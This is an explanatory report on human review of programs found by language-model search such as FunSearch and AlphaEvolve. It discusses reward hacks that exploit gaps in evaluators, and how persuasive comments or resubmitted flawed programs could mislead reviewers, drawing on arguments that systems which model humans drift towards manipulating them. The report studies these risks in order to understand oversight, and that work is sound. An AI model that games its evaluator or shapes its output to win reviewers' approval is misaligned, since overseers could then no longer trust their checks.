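# Human review of programs found by language-model search: does it bring back pressure to model and persuade people?

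## How language models search for programs, and where people review them

Program search with a language model finds algorithms by trial and error. The model writes many variants of a piece of code, an automatic test scores each one, and the better ones go back to the model as the basis for the next round. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Mathematicians use them to look for objects with extreme properties, such as very dense packings, and engineers use them to speed up data centres, chips and AI training. AlphaEvolve has been open to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026. That month, Beyer (2026) promised them "human-readable, optimized code" in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

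An automatic test can check the second half of that promise, but judging the first half is left to whoever reads the code. In this report, the proposer is the language model that writes or edits candidate programs, and the evaluator is the fixed code that runs each candidate and returns its scores. A reviewer is a person who inspects, selects, deploys or publishes programs after the evaluator has scored them.

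### One cycle of the search

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, an old question in combinatorics. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position modulo 3. Geometrically, this means that no three of the points lie on a line. Mathematicians want the largest cap set for each n and know its exact size only up to n = 6. Checking a proposed cap set is easy, but finding a large one by brute force is infeasible because the search space for n = 8 already has around 3^1600 possibilities.

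To search for cap sets, the researchers wrote a short program skeleton by hand and left one function, `priority`, for the model to write. The skeleton uses `priority` to give every vector a number and sorts the vectors from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list and adds each vector that does not form a line with two vectors already in the set. The evaluator checks the finished set and returns its size. Only `priority` changes during the search. Its first version returned zero for every vector, so it ranked them all equally.

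One cycle then runs as follows.

1. FunSearch samples earlier programs from its database, which holds working versions of `priority` with their scores. The database keeps several separate populations, or islands, so that the whole search does not settle early on one idea. FunSearch picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It builds a prompt from the two programs. The weaker one comes first under the name `priority_v0`, the stronger one second as `priority_v1`, and the prompt ends with the bare header of a function called `priority_v2`.
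3. The proposer writes the body of the new function.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with that function for several values of n and combines the results into one score, for instance by taking the mean.
5. The new program enters the database with its score. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, run over their time or memory limit, or produce invalid output.

FunSearch also periodically deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

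The published results took on the order of a million samples from the proposer. In dimension 8, the search found a cap set of 512 vectors, where the largest previously known had 496. The proposer was Codey, a code model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and its weights did not change during the search. All the progress from a run was therefore stored in the database, and the proposer received it as two snippets of code at a time. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model used little context about the problem and served mostly as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs. But because it was trained on code that people wrote, it tended to write code with similar traits.

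The skeleton also left few ways to cheat. The hand-written part adds only vectors that keep the set valid, whatever numbers `priority` returns, and the evaluator checks the set again at the end.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept this cycle and enlarged nearly every part of it. AlphaEvolve evolves entire files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. The user marks the blocks that may change, and the remaining code serves as the skeleton. The proposer usually returns edits, each pairing a passage of the current code with its replacement. An evaluation may take hours on specialised hardware, whereas FunSearch needed one that finished within 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve's evaluation can also return several scores, such as speed and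 accuracy, and users can add a language model's grade for a quality such as simplicity.

The prompts also grew, and can now contain a problem description, user instructions, equations and whole research papers as well as earlier programs and their scores. With stronger models and these longer prompts, thousands of samples were enough for work that had taken FunSearch millions. The proposer also receives far more text written by people than it did in FunSearch, where a prompt contained two code snippets.

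Whether reviewers need to read the program or only its output depends on how the user sets the task. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what the paper calls search mode. In this mode, each evolved program searches for a mathematical object within a fixed time budget, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. Such programs are hard to interpret, but that matters less because the mathematician can study the object instead. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every problem size, and people have to read that program because it is itself the discovery.

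The system has kept changing. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists a limit of 100,000 programs per experiment and Gemini 4 Argon as the default proposer for experiments created since October 26, 2026. An experiment keeps the model it started with, but a user who starts a new one a few months later may get a different proposer without asking for it.

AlphaEvolve still separates the code that evolves from the code that scores it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, describes it as optimising a Python script whose quality only the scoring code measures. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers that the score is computed by the evaluator, "never by the LLM, and never by a person". AlphaEvolve cannot search for solutions to a task if someone has to judge each one by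 hand.

A fixed evaluator can still have gaps that its writer missed. A reward hack is a program that scores well by exploiting such a gap instead of doing the intended task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mathematician whose run invented a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". An evaluator that measures such a list gets whatever number the program supplies. Georgiev and colleagues found hacks where the evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points, and a function can be positive at all of those points but negative between them. These hacks work even though AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator.

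### Where people act

Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, which the system runs by itself, from an outer loop, in which people set up the runs, interpret them and try again. The evaluator's choices at every step of the inner loop are in-loop selection, and people's choices between or after runs are outer-loop selection. The study followed 11 academic mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, about 200 each, so they repeated the outer loop often.

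People first get involved when they write the evaluator. On Google's cloud service, the customer builds and hosts it, while Google supplies the models, the database and the prompting system. The customer also writes the starting program and the problem statement, whose wording can determine the result. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite plane of q² points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. After they told it that a set could leave out roughly q^(3/2) points, it found several that did. The evaluator can also reflect human taste. For goals that nobody can put into a formula, Google Cloud suggests having an expert pick the better output in each of many pairs, fitting a statistical model to the choices, and using that model as the score.

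During a run, the mathematicians checked their experiments several times on the first day, then daily or less. They seldom read the programs, which can number many tens of thousands in a run and are often thousands of lines long. Instead, they looked at the curve of scores over time, the objects that the programs had constructed, and pictures of those objects. They also had short summaries, written by a language model, of what a program was doing. Bäuerle and colleagues found that these summaries were vague, but that people used them to decide which programs to look at more closely. So people do some of their reviewing during a run from a model's description of the code, without reading the code.

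A person may then stop the run, change the setup and restart it. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* advises pausing if the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 programs, then revising the problem description or the penalties. Reward hacks are another common reason to restart. One mathematician said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The usual routine was to do a short exploratory run, see what had gone wrong, repair the evaluator and start again. People can also use one promising program as the seed of a new experiment, so that every later program descends from one a person chose. Reading the code can also shape a restart. The FunSearch researchers spotted a symmetry in one program's code and narrowed their next search to match it.

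After the search, someone chooses a program, which can be as simple as taking the top one if there is only one score. When programs are judged on several scores, there may be no single best program, and Google Cloud's advice allows for taking the n-th best, depending on which trade-off suits the user.

When a program is going to be deployed, other people get involved, and they often run their own tests. Google's engineers tested an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the rule in production, so they rolled it out across all their data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Chip designers validated an evolved change to an arithmetic circuit, and human experts confirmed that an evolved piece of low-level code for running language models was correct for all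 possible inputs. When reviewers can check a program this thoroughly, they can accept it even if it looks odd. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one evolved circuit design "counterintuitive", but it still went into the next generation of chips.

The last human review comes before publication, when mathematicians decide which constructions deserve a paper and how much checking they need first. For some of the finite-geometry results in the study by Georgiev and colleagues, a second AI system wrote the proof and a third turned it into a form that a computer could verify. In higher dimensions the proofs were too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

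People no longer have to perform all of these steps themselves. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let a coding assistant design the experiment, run and monitor it, and help build the best program into the user's code. Someone who works this way may first see the program when the assistant proposes adding it to their code.

### The second judgement

Renaming every variable in a `priority` function, or adding a false comment, doesn't change the size of the cap set it produces, so it doesn't change the evaluator's score. But such changes can affect how human reviewers judge the program. Novikov and colleagues list as an advantage that AlphaEvolve presents circuit changes in Verilog, the language hardware engineers already use, because this fosters trust and makes adoption easier. That is a sensible reason to prefer readable output, but it also means that a program's chance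 of adoption depends partly on something the evaluator never measured.

This second judgement may reward programs for looking right as well as for being right, and that reward may get back to the proposer. If it does, the proposer could come to carry information about what its reviewers approve of and what they overlook, and their approval would then be weaker evidence that a program is good. The pressure may be weak, though, because people select so few programs. FunSearch's evaluator ran and scored about a million samples to produce its results, and the researchers picked out a few programs to study and print. A few choices carry little information within one run, but they can carry more if they seed the next run or influence the model that proposes later programs.

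## Why approval means less when a system models its reviewers

The worry that approval can lose its value is older than FunSearch. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that know little about people, partly because people can check the work of such systems more reliably. They had in mind AI systems far more general than a program search, but their argument also applies to reviewing code.

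### The transit planner and the independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a future AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders aren't sure it is safe. They run it first on invented data about an ordinary city and then on data about much stranger ones. Each time it returns a sensible-looking design, with metrics and arguments in its favour. The builders then have to decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend on whether the system has a human model, meaning information that predicts what people think, approve of or fail to notice.

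The argument starts from the difference between what people would want on reflection and what they approve after a limited look. Usually, a design that meets one standard also meets the other. If a system models traffic, tunnels and costs but not its judges, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. A system that can also predict approval could succeed by producing whatever its judges like. When the two standards conflict, the builders should expect the approved design to look better than it is, because they checked it by how it looked.

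People also care about not being fooled, so a complete model of their preferences would include that, but the builders would then be relying on the system to have learned this preference and to act on it. If it hasn't, Kumar and Garrabrant expect people to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. They compare this to an exam. The score reflects a student's knowledge if the student studied the material, but a high score may reflect little more than skill at passing that exam if the student studied past papers instead.

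On this view, the builders need an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. A model of humans raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and its auditors' judgement.

Taken literally, that measure is too broad. A skilled designer and a skilled auditor will often agree even if they know nothing about each other, because both respond to quality. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a related objection. An audit checks whether a design suits people's preferences, so a system that passes must already have some information about those preferences. The argument still holds if it is limited to information about the auditor's mistakes. The concern is then I(output; verdict | quality), the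 mutual information between output and verdict given the output's true quality. An audit is independent when the system has no information about the audit's errors and nobody has selected the system to exploit them.

### What persuasive comments do to a review

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 1,000 programs have passed the evaluator and 100 of them hide a flaw it missed. Reviewers accept 810 of the 900 sound programs (90%) and 20 of the 100 flawed ones (20%). Of the 830 accepted programs, 2.4% are flawed, down from 10% before the review.

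Programs can also have appeal, meaning features that raise their chance of approval whether or not they are good. Suppose that persuasive comments raise the acceptance of flawed programs from 20% to 60%, while the acceptance of sound ones stays at 90%. Reviewers then accept 60 flawed programs along with the 810 sound ones, so 6.9% of accepted programs are flawed. Approval now multiplies the odds that a program is sound by only 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), down from 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). If persuasion raised the acceptance of flawed programs to 90%, approval would carry no information about whether a program is sound.

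### When rejected programs come back

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a system with no model of people can end up producing designs that fool its reviewers. When builders spot a flaw in a test design, they reject it, debug the system and run it again until a design passes, so the whole process favours designs that fool the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They think the pressure towards approval is stronger when a system models people, because it then acts within the system's own search, and does so far more often.

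We can test that claim with the same numbers. Suppose comments persuade nobody, but rejected programs are resubmitted with the same flaw but a different appearance. Each program gets up to five independent reviews. A flawed program then has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing at least one review, and a sound program is almost certain to pass. Reviewers accept about 67 flawed programs and 900 sound ones, so about 7.0% of accepted programs are flawed. Allowing five reviews therefore raises the flawed share roughly as much as comments that triple the acceptance of flawed programs, even if the system has no model of its reviewers.

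This result depends on each review being independent of earlier ones. If a reviewer who catches a flaw once would catch it every time, resubmitting gains nothing and the share stays at 2.4%. Independence is more plausible when a different person reads the new version, or when rewritten comments draw the reader's attention elsewhere. The result also depends on nobody repairing the rejected programs. If half of the flawed programs that reviewers reject in each round come back repaired, the final share is about 3.3%, and reviewers also accept about 65 repaired programs.

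A team can also discard a rejected program and draw a new one from the same source. The flawed share then stays at 2.4% however many programs the team rejects. MacDermott (2025) made this point in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, about tests of whole AI models for misalignment, meaning goals their developers don't want. In his example, 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and train another with a randomly chosen method, half of the models that pass are aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they instead train the model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, MacDermott expects the aligned share to fall back to about 10%.

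A flawed program that is rejected and returns with the same flaw but new comments is closer to the model trained to pass review. So it matters whether the flaw survives rejection, as well as how often people reject programs. Kumar and Garrabrant's reason for calling outer-loop pressure weaker addresses only how often people reject them.

Real teams fall in between. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier results to choose their next attempt. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, adds that attempts by the same community are never truly independent, so each failure is also evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than they seemed. The reply also argues that holding a test back is not always better, because training on it may improve the models more than it spoils the test. The same can be true of programs. If reviewers' feedback cut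 the flawed share of submissions from 10% to 2%, only 1.3% of accepted programs would be flawed, even if reviewers accepted 60% of the flawed ones.

### How much information a choice supplies

When the outer loop selects one of k programs, the choice has k possible outcomes, so it supplies at most log₂ k bits to whatever comes after it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one program out of 20 supplies at most 4.3 bits, and choosing the best of a million supplies at most about 20. An accept-or-reject verdict supplies at most one bit, and only about 0.66 bits in the first example above, where reviewers accept 83% of programs. Much of that information concerns quality or repeats what the evaluator's score had already shown, so the part that concerns appeal is smaller.

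The ceiling applies to a single choice, so five choices of one program in 20 could supply almost 22 bits, and users restart their searches often. A reviewer who also writes down what to change can supply far more, because there are many more possible instructions than 20. The evaluator supplies bits much faster than reviewers do, since it selects at every step. But in a search like the one for cap sets, those bits concern the size of the set and contain no information about what reviewers like.

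It doesn't take many bits to mislead a reviewer. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied a scientist who computes many statistics from one dataset and reports the most striking. Each statistic is a true value plus noise. They proved that the average exaggeration in the reported value is at most

σ√(2I),

where σ is the scale of the noise and I is the mutual information between the scientist's choice and the computed statistics, in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). If the scientist picks the statistic before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias.

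The result also applies to reviewers if we treat their errors as the noise. Suppose a reviewer picks the highest-rated of m equally good programs. The choice then depends only on the reviewer's errors, and I is at most the natural logarithm of m. On average, the reviewer overrates the winner by at most 2.4σ with 20 programs and at most 5.3σ with a million. The limit roughly doubles even though the pool is 50,000 times as large. Kumar and Garrabrant are right that a handful of human choices is a weaker force than a million automatic ones, but the gap is smaller than those counts suggest.

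None of this covers what the proposer does before anyone selects. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied drawing n outputs from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. They proved that this shifts the output from the model's usual output by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3 bits for n = 20, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. But the shift is measured from the model's usual output, whatever that output is like. If a proposer already puts reassuring comments on every program, selecting for them changes nothing and the distance is zero, but the comments are still reassuring.

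With only a few choices, reviewers can also select for a habit that the proposer shows only some of the time. Suppose one program in 20 comes with comments that win reviewers over. A batch of 20 then has a 64% chance of containing at least one such program, and a reviewer who falls for the comments will pick it. If only one program in a million had such comments, the chance would be 0.002%. A little selection can therefore spread a habit that is already common, but it can't build up a rare skill. The proposer learns its common habits in training, from text that people wrote and, for many models, from people's ratings of earlier answers.

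### Selection, models of readers and the aim to persuade

The origin of the persuasive comments doesn't change the 6.9% share, but it does affect what reviewers should expect next. It is easy to mistake evidence of selection for evidence that the proposer models its reviewers or has the goal of persuading them.

Selection can favor persuasive comments even if nothing in the system models people. Comments vary from program to program, and the persuasive ones survive when reviewers choose, much as flowers evolved to attract bees. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Alexander Novikov, one of the FunSearch researchers, as saying that FunSearch's creativity on the cap set problem was "a product of hill climbing in the code space". He also described attempts by the search to hack its objective. A search can therefore find gaps in an evaluator without understanding it, and could find gaps in a reviewer's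 attention the same way if people selected often enough.

A proposer that models its readers has information about how they will react. It may predict, for instance, that a programmer will expect a function called `is_valid` to return true or false. Any language model trained on human code has some information like this, and most uses of it are harmless, such as avoiding code that would confuse a reader.

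A proposer that aims to persuade includes features because they will win approval. A strong sign of this would be that it mentions a known flaw to a careful reviewer but leaves it out for a careless one. Comments that change when the prompt describes a different reviewer, while the code still computes the same thing, would be weaker evidence, because a helpful writer also explains more to a beginner than to an expert.

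The difference matters when reviewers improve. If persuasive comments have only survived selection, a reviewer who learns to ignore them removes their advantage, and the search needs many more human choices to find new ones. A proposer that models its readers well could adjust as soon as it had some information about the new reviewer. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point when they call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system would need largely the same knowledge to cause misunderstandings as to avoid them.

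### People as subject matter and as audience

A program can also predict people's behavior without predicting that of its reviewers. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to write short programs that model how people and animals learn from rewards. For each of three species, the programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models.

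In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) went on to use AlphaEvolve with five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. In the human task, a person repeatedly presses one of four keys and receives 1 to 100 points, with rewards that shift over time. An evolved program takes the person's last choice and reward, plus a running memory of earlier trials, and returns a probability for each possible next choice. The evaluator scores the program by how well it predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it to that person's data.

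Such a program models people, but it would not help get bad code past a reviewer, because it contains information about how people press keys for points and none about which comments they trust. With the fly data, the subject is a fly and the audience is still human scientists, so the two don't overlap at all.

AlphaEvolve first searches only for programs that fit the data, so readability is not yet a criterion. The best of these programs predict behaviour about as well as neural networks do. They have plenty of comments and familiar variable names, but the researchers found them hard to interpret because they are so long and repetitive. AlphaEvolve then searches for simpler programs that keep most of the fit. Finally, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites each simplified program solely to make it easier for people to read, leaving its predictions about the subject unchanged.

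Kasenberg and colleagues at first misread one part of the programs for the human task. The rule for updating the value of a chosen key looked like gradual learning, in which each new reward shifts a stored value a little. Automatic tests that removed parts of the programs showed that a simpler rule was enough, in which the latest reward replaces the old value. Combined with gradual changes to the values of the other keys, this rule implied an odd pattern in which a high reward on the last trial should make people repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials should make them more likely to switch. The researchers looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

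That check is much closer to an independent audit than another reading of the code would have been, because comments and variable names couldn't change which keys people had pressed. It isn't fully independent, because the search had already selected programs for how well they fit part of the same dataset.

Subject and audience are harder to separate in the proposer than in the finished program. In an earlier version of the FunSearch work, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) got better programs when the prompt described the dataset and suggested a standard framework for modelling learning. The proposer could then draw on scientists' writing about learning, which also contains information about what they consider a plausible model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that adds evaluation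 steps human modellers usually carry out themselves. Those steps may well produce better models, but once a search has optimised for part of the modellers' standard, meeting that part is weaker evidence than when they applied it only at the end.

### What it would cost to give up human oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on AI that works without human models. Shah thought this would sacrifice too much. He and Garrabrant debated the question, most fully in 2021.

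Shah first argued that people want only a tiny fraction of the things a powerful system could do, and that picking out that fraction takes a great deal of information about people. A system without this information would be less useful than its competitors, so keeping human models out would work only if every developer held back or one was far ahead. He agreed that fewer independent audits would add some risk, other things being equal. But he thought designing the system well mattered far more, and he expected human oversight of how a system reasons to help with that.

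By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason for keeping people out of a system's reasoning had shifted from audits to the need for a clear boundary. He thought that, with enough work, inspectors might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to follow their guidance from one that thinks about them to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to exclude people from the system's reasoning altogether, at least for tasks such as designing better transistors.

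Both thought that the task matters, since a system for marketing has to learn more about people than a system for physics. They also came to agree that the kind of feedback matters. Feedback on results alone can be fairly independent of human taste, but people who also judge how the system reached those results give it a lot of information about themselves. Shah said that he hadn't appreciated this before the discussion. But a system that never gets feedback on its reasoning has to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and may end up with methods that nobody understands.

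Garrabrant was unsure which of these risks was greater and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation, and guessed that the approach with human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work. So they disagreed largely about how well people can oversee a system that knows a lot about them.

Program search combines features of both approaches. The evaluator scores only results, unless someone builds human taste into the scoring. Reviewers who read the code judge how the program works, and so pass on information about themselves. But Garrabrant's clear line can't be drawn here, because the proposer learned from human-written text. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated virtual environment.

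If human review ended, the proposer would therefore still know something about people. Ending review would remove the reward for appealing to reviewers, but also the people who catch reward hacks. Losing them would reduce safety only a little for cap sets, because a short piece of code can check every condition that matters. It would reduce safety much more for a rule that assigns jobs across a company's data centres, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the rule might fail.

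## Comments, names and layout that the evaluator does not score

People who review an evolved program read its comments and variable names as well as its instructions. Comments, names and layout are unscored text, which can change without changing what the program computes. The evaluator gives no reward for writing this text well, or at all, but evolved programs often contain a lot of it.

### Where the text comes from

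The comments, names and layout come mostly from the proposer's training on code that people wrote. Romera-Paredes and colleagues contrast FunSearch with traditional genetic programming, which changes programs by rules instead of with a language model and has no bias towards human-like code. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), for example, evolved machine-learning algorithms from basic operations without a language model, and the researchers had to delete redundant instructions and move related lines together to make the code readable.

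A proposer's changes follow patterns even when nothing selects for those patterns. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains of 300 changes in which a language model modified a small program, and they accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved anything. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. The researchers saw no comparable convergence when they instead replaced random parts of the program, as genetic programming does.

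The programs in this experiment steered a simulated agent around a grid and were written in a tiny language without comments, so the result is about structure rather than wording. But Gurkan and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which language models rewrote texts one after another. The texts drifted towards particular levels of positivity, toxicity and difficulty. Comments that a proposer rewrites many times may drift towards the proposer's usual tone in the same way, even if no reader selects for that tone.

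That tone probably depends on the model. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that code from different language models tends to differ in style. A user who changes the proposer but keeps the evaluator may therefore get programs that read quite differently.

The search framework can add text too. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025) adapts FunSearch to look for sets of bit strings that a receiver can still tell apart after some bits go missing. The first prompt ends with the header of a function for the model to write. The header already includes the description "Improved version of priority_v0", which stays the same whether or not the function is better.

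### Comments in two published programs

The FunSearch paper includes a short evolved rule for packing items into as few bins as possible. Its four comments, such as "Penalize bins with large capacities", are easy to follow. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note in the caption that people added them by hand. The evolved function for cap sets in the same paper has no comments.

Weindel and Heckel also annotated one of their evolved functions by hand. One comment points out that a condition in the code "has no effect", because the characters it tests for never occur in the input. The comment makes the program look worse, but it helps the reader. The condition had survived the search because it didn't lower the score.

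AlphaEvolve's best-known program has comments of its own. It searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Mathematically, it tries to write a three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, and the number of pieces, called the rank, is the number of multiplications needed. Novikov and colleagues printed the changes that AlphaEvolve made to this program over 15 mutations. Where the program sets its random starting values, two new comments stand one above the other:

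- "Initialize with a smaller scale to encourage finding low-rank solutions."
- "Increase scale slightly for better exploration."

In the original program, a setting called `init_scale` ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 and controlled how widely the starting values spread. The evolved program lets that setting range from 0.1 to 1.0 and multiplies it by 0.2, so the actual scale now runs from 0.02 to 0.2. This is much smaller than before, which matches the first comment. The second comment makes sense only if some version in between had an even smaller scale. A later mutation probably raised the scale a little, added the second comment to describe the change, and left the first one in place. Someone who sees only the finished program can't tell which version each comment refers to.

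Testing whether the smaller scale encourages low-rank solutions would mean running the program with and without the change, because arithmetic can't settle a question of cause and effect. The evaluator for this task already measures the lowest rank found and how many random starts reach it. The tester would also have to retune `init_scale`, because a wider range for that setting could make up for the missing factor of 0.2.

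*AutoML-Zero* used this kind of test. It removed six interesting sections of its best evolved algorithm one at a time, each time retuning all the constants and measuring the loss in accuracy. It deleted the two sections that made no significant difference, then confirmed the other four by adding them to an algorithm that lacked them.

Sometimes careful reading is enough to show that a comment is misleading. Another comment in the AlphaEvolve program introduces a "hallucination loss" that "encourages exploration by randomly replacing values". The code does replace some values at random, but only after the program has rebuilt the array from its pieces. The program measures the main error, the distance from the target array, on that rebuilt array, so the random values affect only two smaller penalties, which push numbers towards whole or half values and keep them from growing too large. This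 may still help, for instance by switching those penalties off at random, but it isn't what most readers would expect from the comment. The program's excellent score isn't evidence that the comment is right, because the score reflects all the changes together.

### How a comment passes from one program to the next

In AlphaEvolve, a comment can spread through a search as follows.

1. The proposer writes an edit that changes a line of code and puts a comment above it.
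2. The evaluator runs the new program. The score would be the same without the comment.
3. The database stores the program's full text together with its score.
4. If the score is high, the search is likely to put this program, comment included, into a later prompt.
5. The proposer edits some other passage of the program. AlphaEvolve replaces only that passage, so the comment passes to the next program unchanged.

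Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene with no benefit of its own spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Comments can spread with useful code in a similar way, and false comments can do so as easily as true ones.

In FunSearch, the language model writes each new function from scratch, so an old comment survives only if the model writes it again. But when FunSearch restarts an island from a copied program, the copy keeps all of the original's text. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it picks examples for a prompt, so a long comment slightly lowers a program's chance of being picked if the search measures length in characters.

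The prompt may also make inherited comments more influential. Novikov and colleagues published a sample prompt that lists earlier programs and their scores under a statement that they "performed well on the task at hand". The programs as a whole did perform well, but the proposer is not told separately whether their comments are accurate. A comment about "better exploration" may lead it to add more randomness, even if the randomness already in the program did nothing.

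The proposer also writes text outside the program. In the same example, it explains in a paragraph why a larger network should help, and then gives its edits. Only the edits enter the program, but some systems now keep the explanations too. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes databases that store each program with its scores, its edits and the model's reasoning. That reasoning can influence the proposer or reviewers if the system shows it to them.

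Searches also produce many programs that differ only in how they are written. Weindel and Heckel found that without a filter, about 66% of the functions stored on each island were duplicates, with the same logic in different syntax. Their filter compares the numbers that functions return and discards a new function if an equivalent one is already stored. Two of three runs with the filter found a function that gave the best possible sizes at every length searched, compared with none of the three runs without it.

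Such a filter also limits selection for appeal, although Weindel and Heckel didn't design it for that. If a search stores ten differently worded versions of one program, someone can pick the one that reads best. The filter keeps only the first version to arrive on each island, regardless of how well it reads.

### What changes during a search

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest record of such searches, with 121 runs using four open frameworks and five language models on 16 problems from mathematics and competitive programming. The runs produced more than 10,000 programs. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels largely agreed with a person's on a sample of 200 edits.

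The most common edits changed numbers, such as a step size or a count of restarts, but some other kinds were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation more efficient. Edits that added or removed an outside library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but there were just 104 of them, and this was the only label on which the model did badly in the comparison with a person.

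None of the nine types is for comments. The closest is refactoring, which includes renaming and reordering code without changing its behaviour. The paper's example of a refactoring moves one definition higher in a C++ program, and the score rises by more than 9,000 points. The old version probably didn't compile, because C++ often requires a definition to come before its first use. So layout is unscored only if changing it leaves the program working. The edit also added a comment that the definition comes before any function that uses it, and changed another to mention that it "is now defined". The word "now" refers to an earlier version that a later reader won't see.

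Other comments in these runs also describe the latest change instead of the program. In one run, Pelleriti and colleagues used a framework to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. One version made 35 fresh starts, with the comment "increased restarts to escape local minima". The next version cut the number to 25, with the comment "balanced restarts and run length". Each comment gives a plausible reason for its change, although the changes went in opposite directions. The score went up after the cut, but this isn't evidence for either comment, because the same edit also made each attempt longer, lowered another setting and deleted the program's final phase.

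Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the progress came from the numbers alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and let a standard optimiser adjust up to eight numbers in each, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. In 13 of the 15 cases where they could compare the result with the best score of the entire run, the optimiser matched or beat that score. It did so without any reasoning about exploration or balance, so many of the reasons that proposers attach to such numbers may be explanations for what was really trial and error.

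Edits also bring back deleted text. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted, usually about five iterations before. This count includes lines that contain only comments. In one case, a setting for the same triangle problem disappeared and returned several times with the same end-of-line comment. A comment that recurs across versions may only be a phrase that the proposer tends to write, but a reviewer could mistake it for a lasting insight.

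When the researchers gave a model the same prompt that had led to a record score, it almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs recovered a median of about 76% of the original score. The exact wording of a winning program is therefore partly luck, and a reviewer might have read quite different comments on a program nearly as good.

### Text that helps the search

Text that the evaluator does not score may survive because it helps the proposer write better code, or only because it appears alongside code that scores well. Researchers can test which by removing the text and checking whether the search gets worse.

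The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Evolution of Heuristics*, by Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024). Their system describes the main idea of each program in a few sentences, called a thought, and evolves the thoughts and code together. They tested it on bin packing and measured how far the number of bins used by each evolved rule exceeded a theoretical minimum. The table gives averages over three runs.

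| What the search kept and showed to the proposer | Excess bins |
|---|---|
| Code only | 2.57% |
| Thoughts only, turned into code for scoring | 2.13% |
| Both, but the proposer wrote a new thought first and the code in a separate step | 0.85% |
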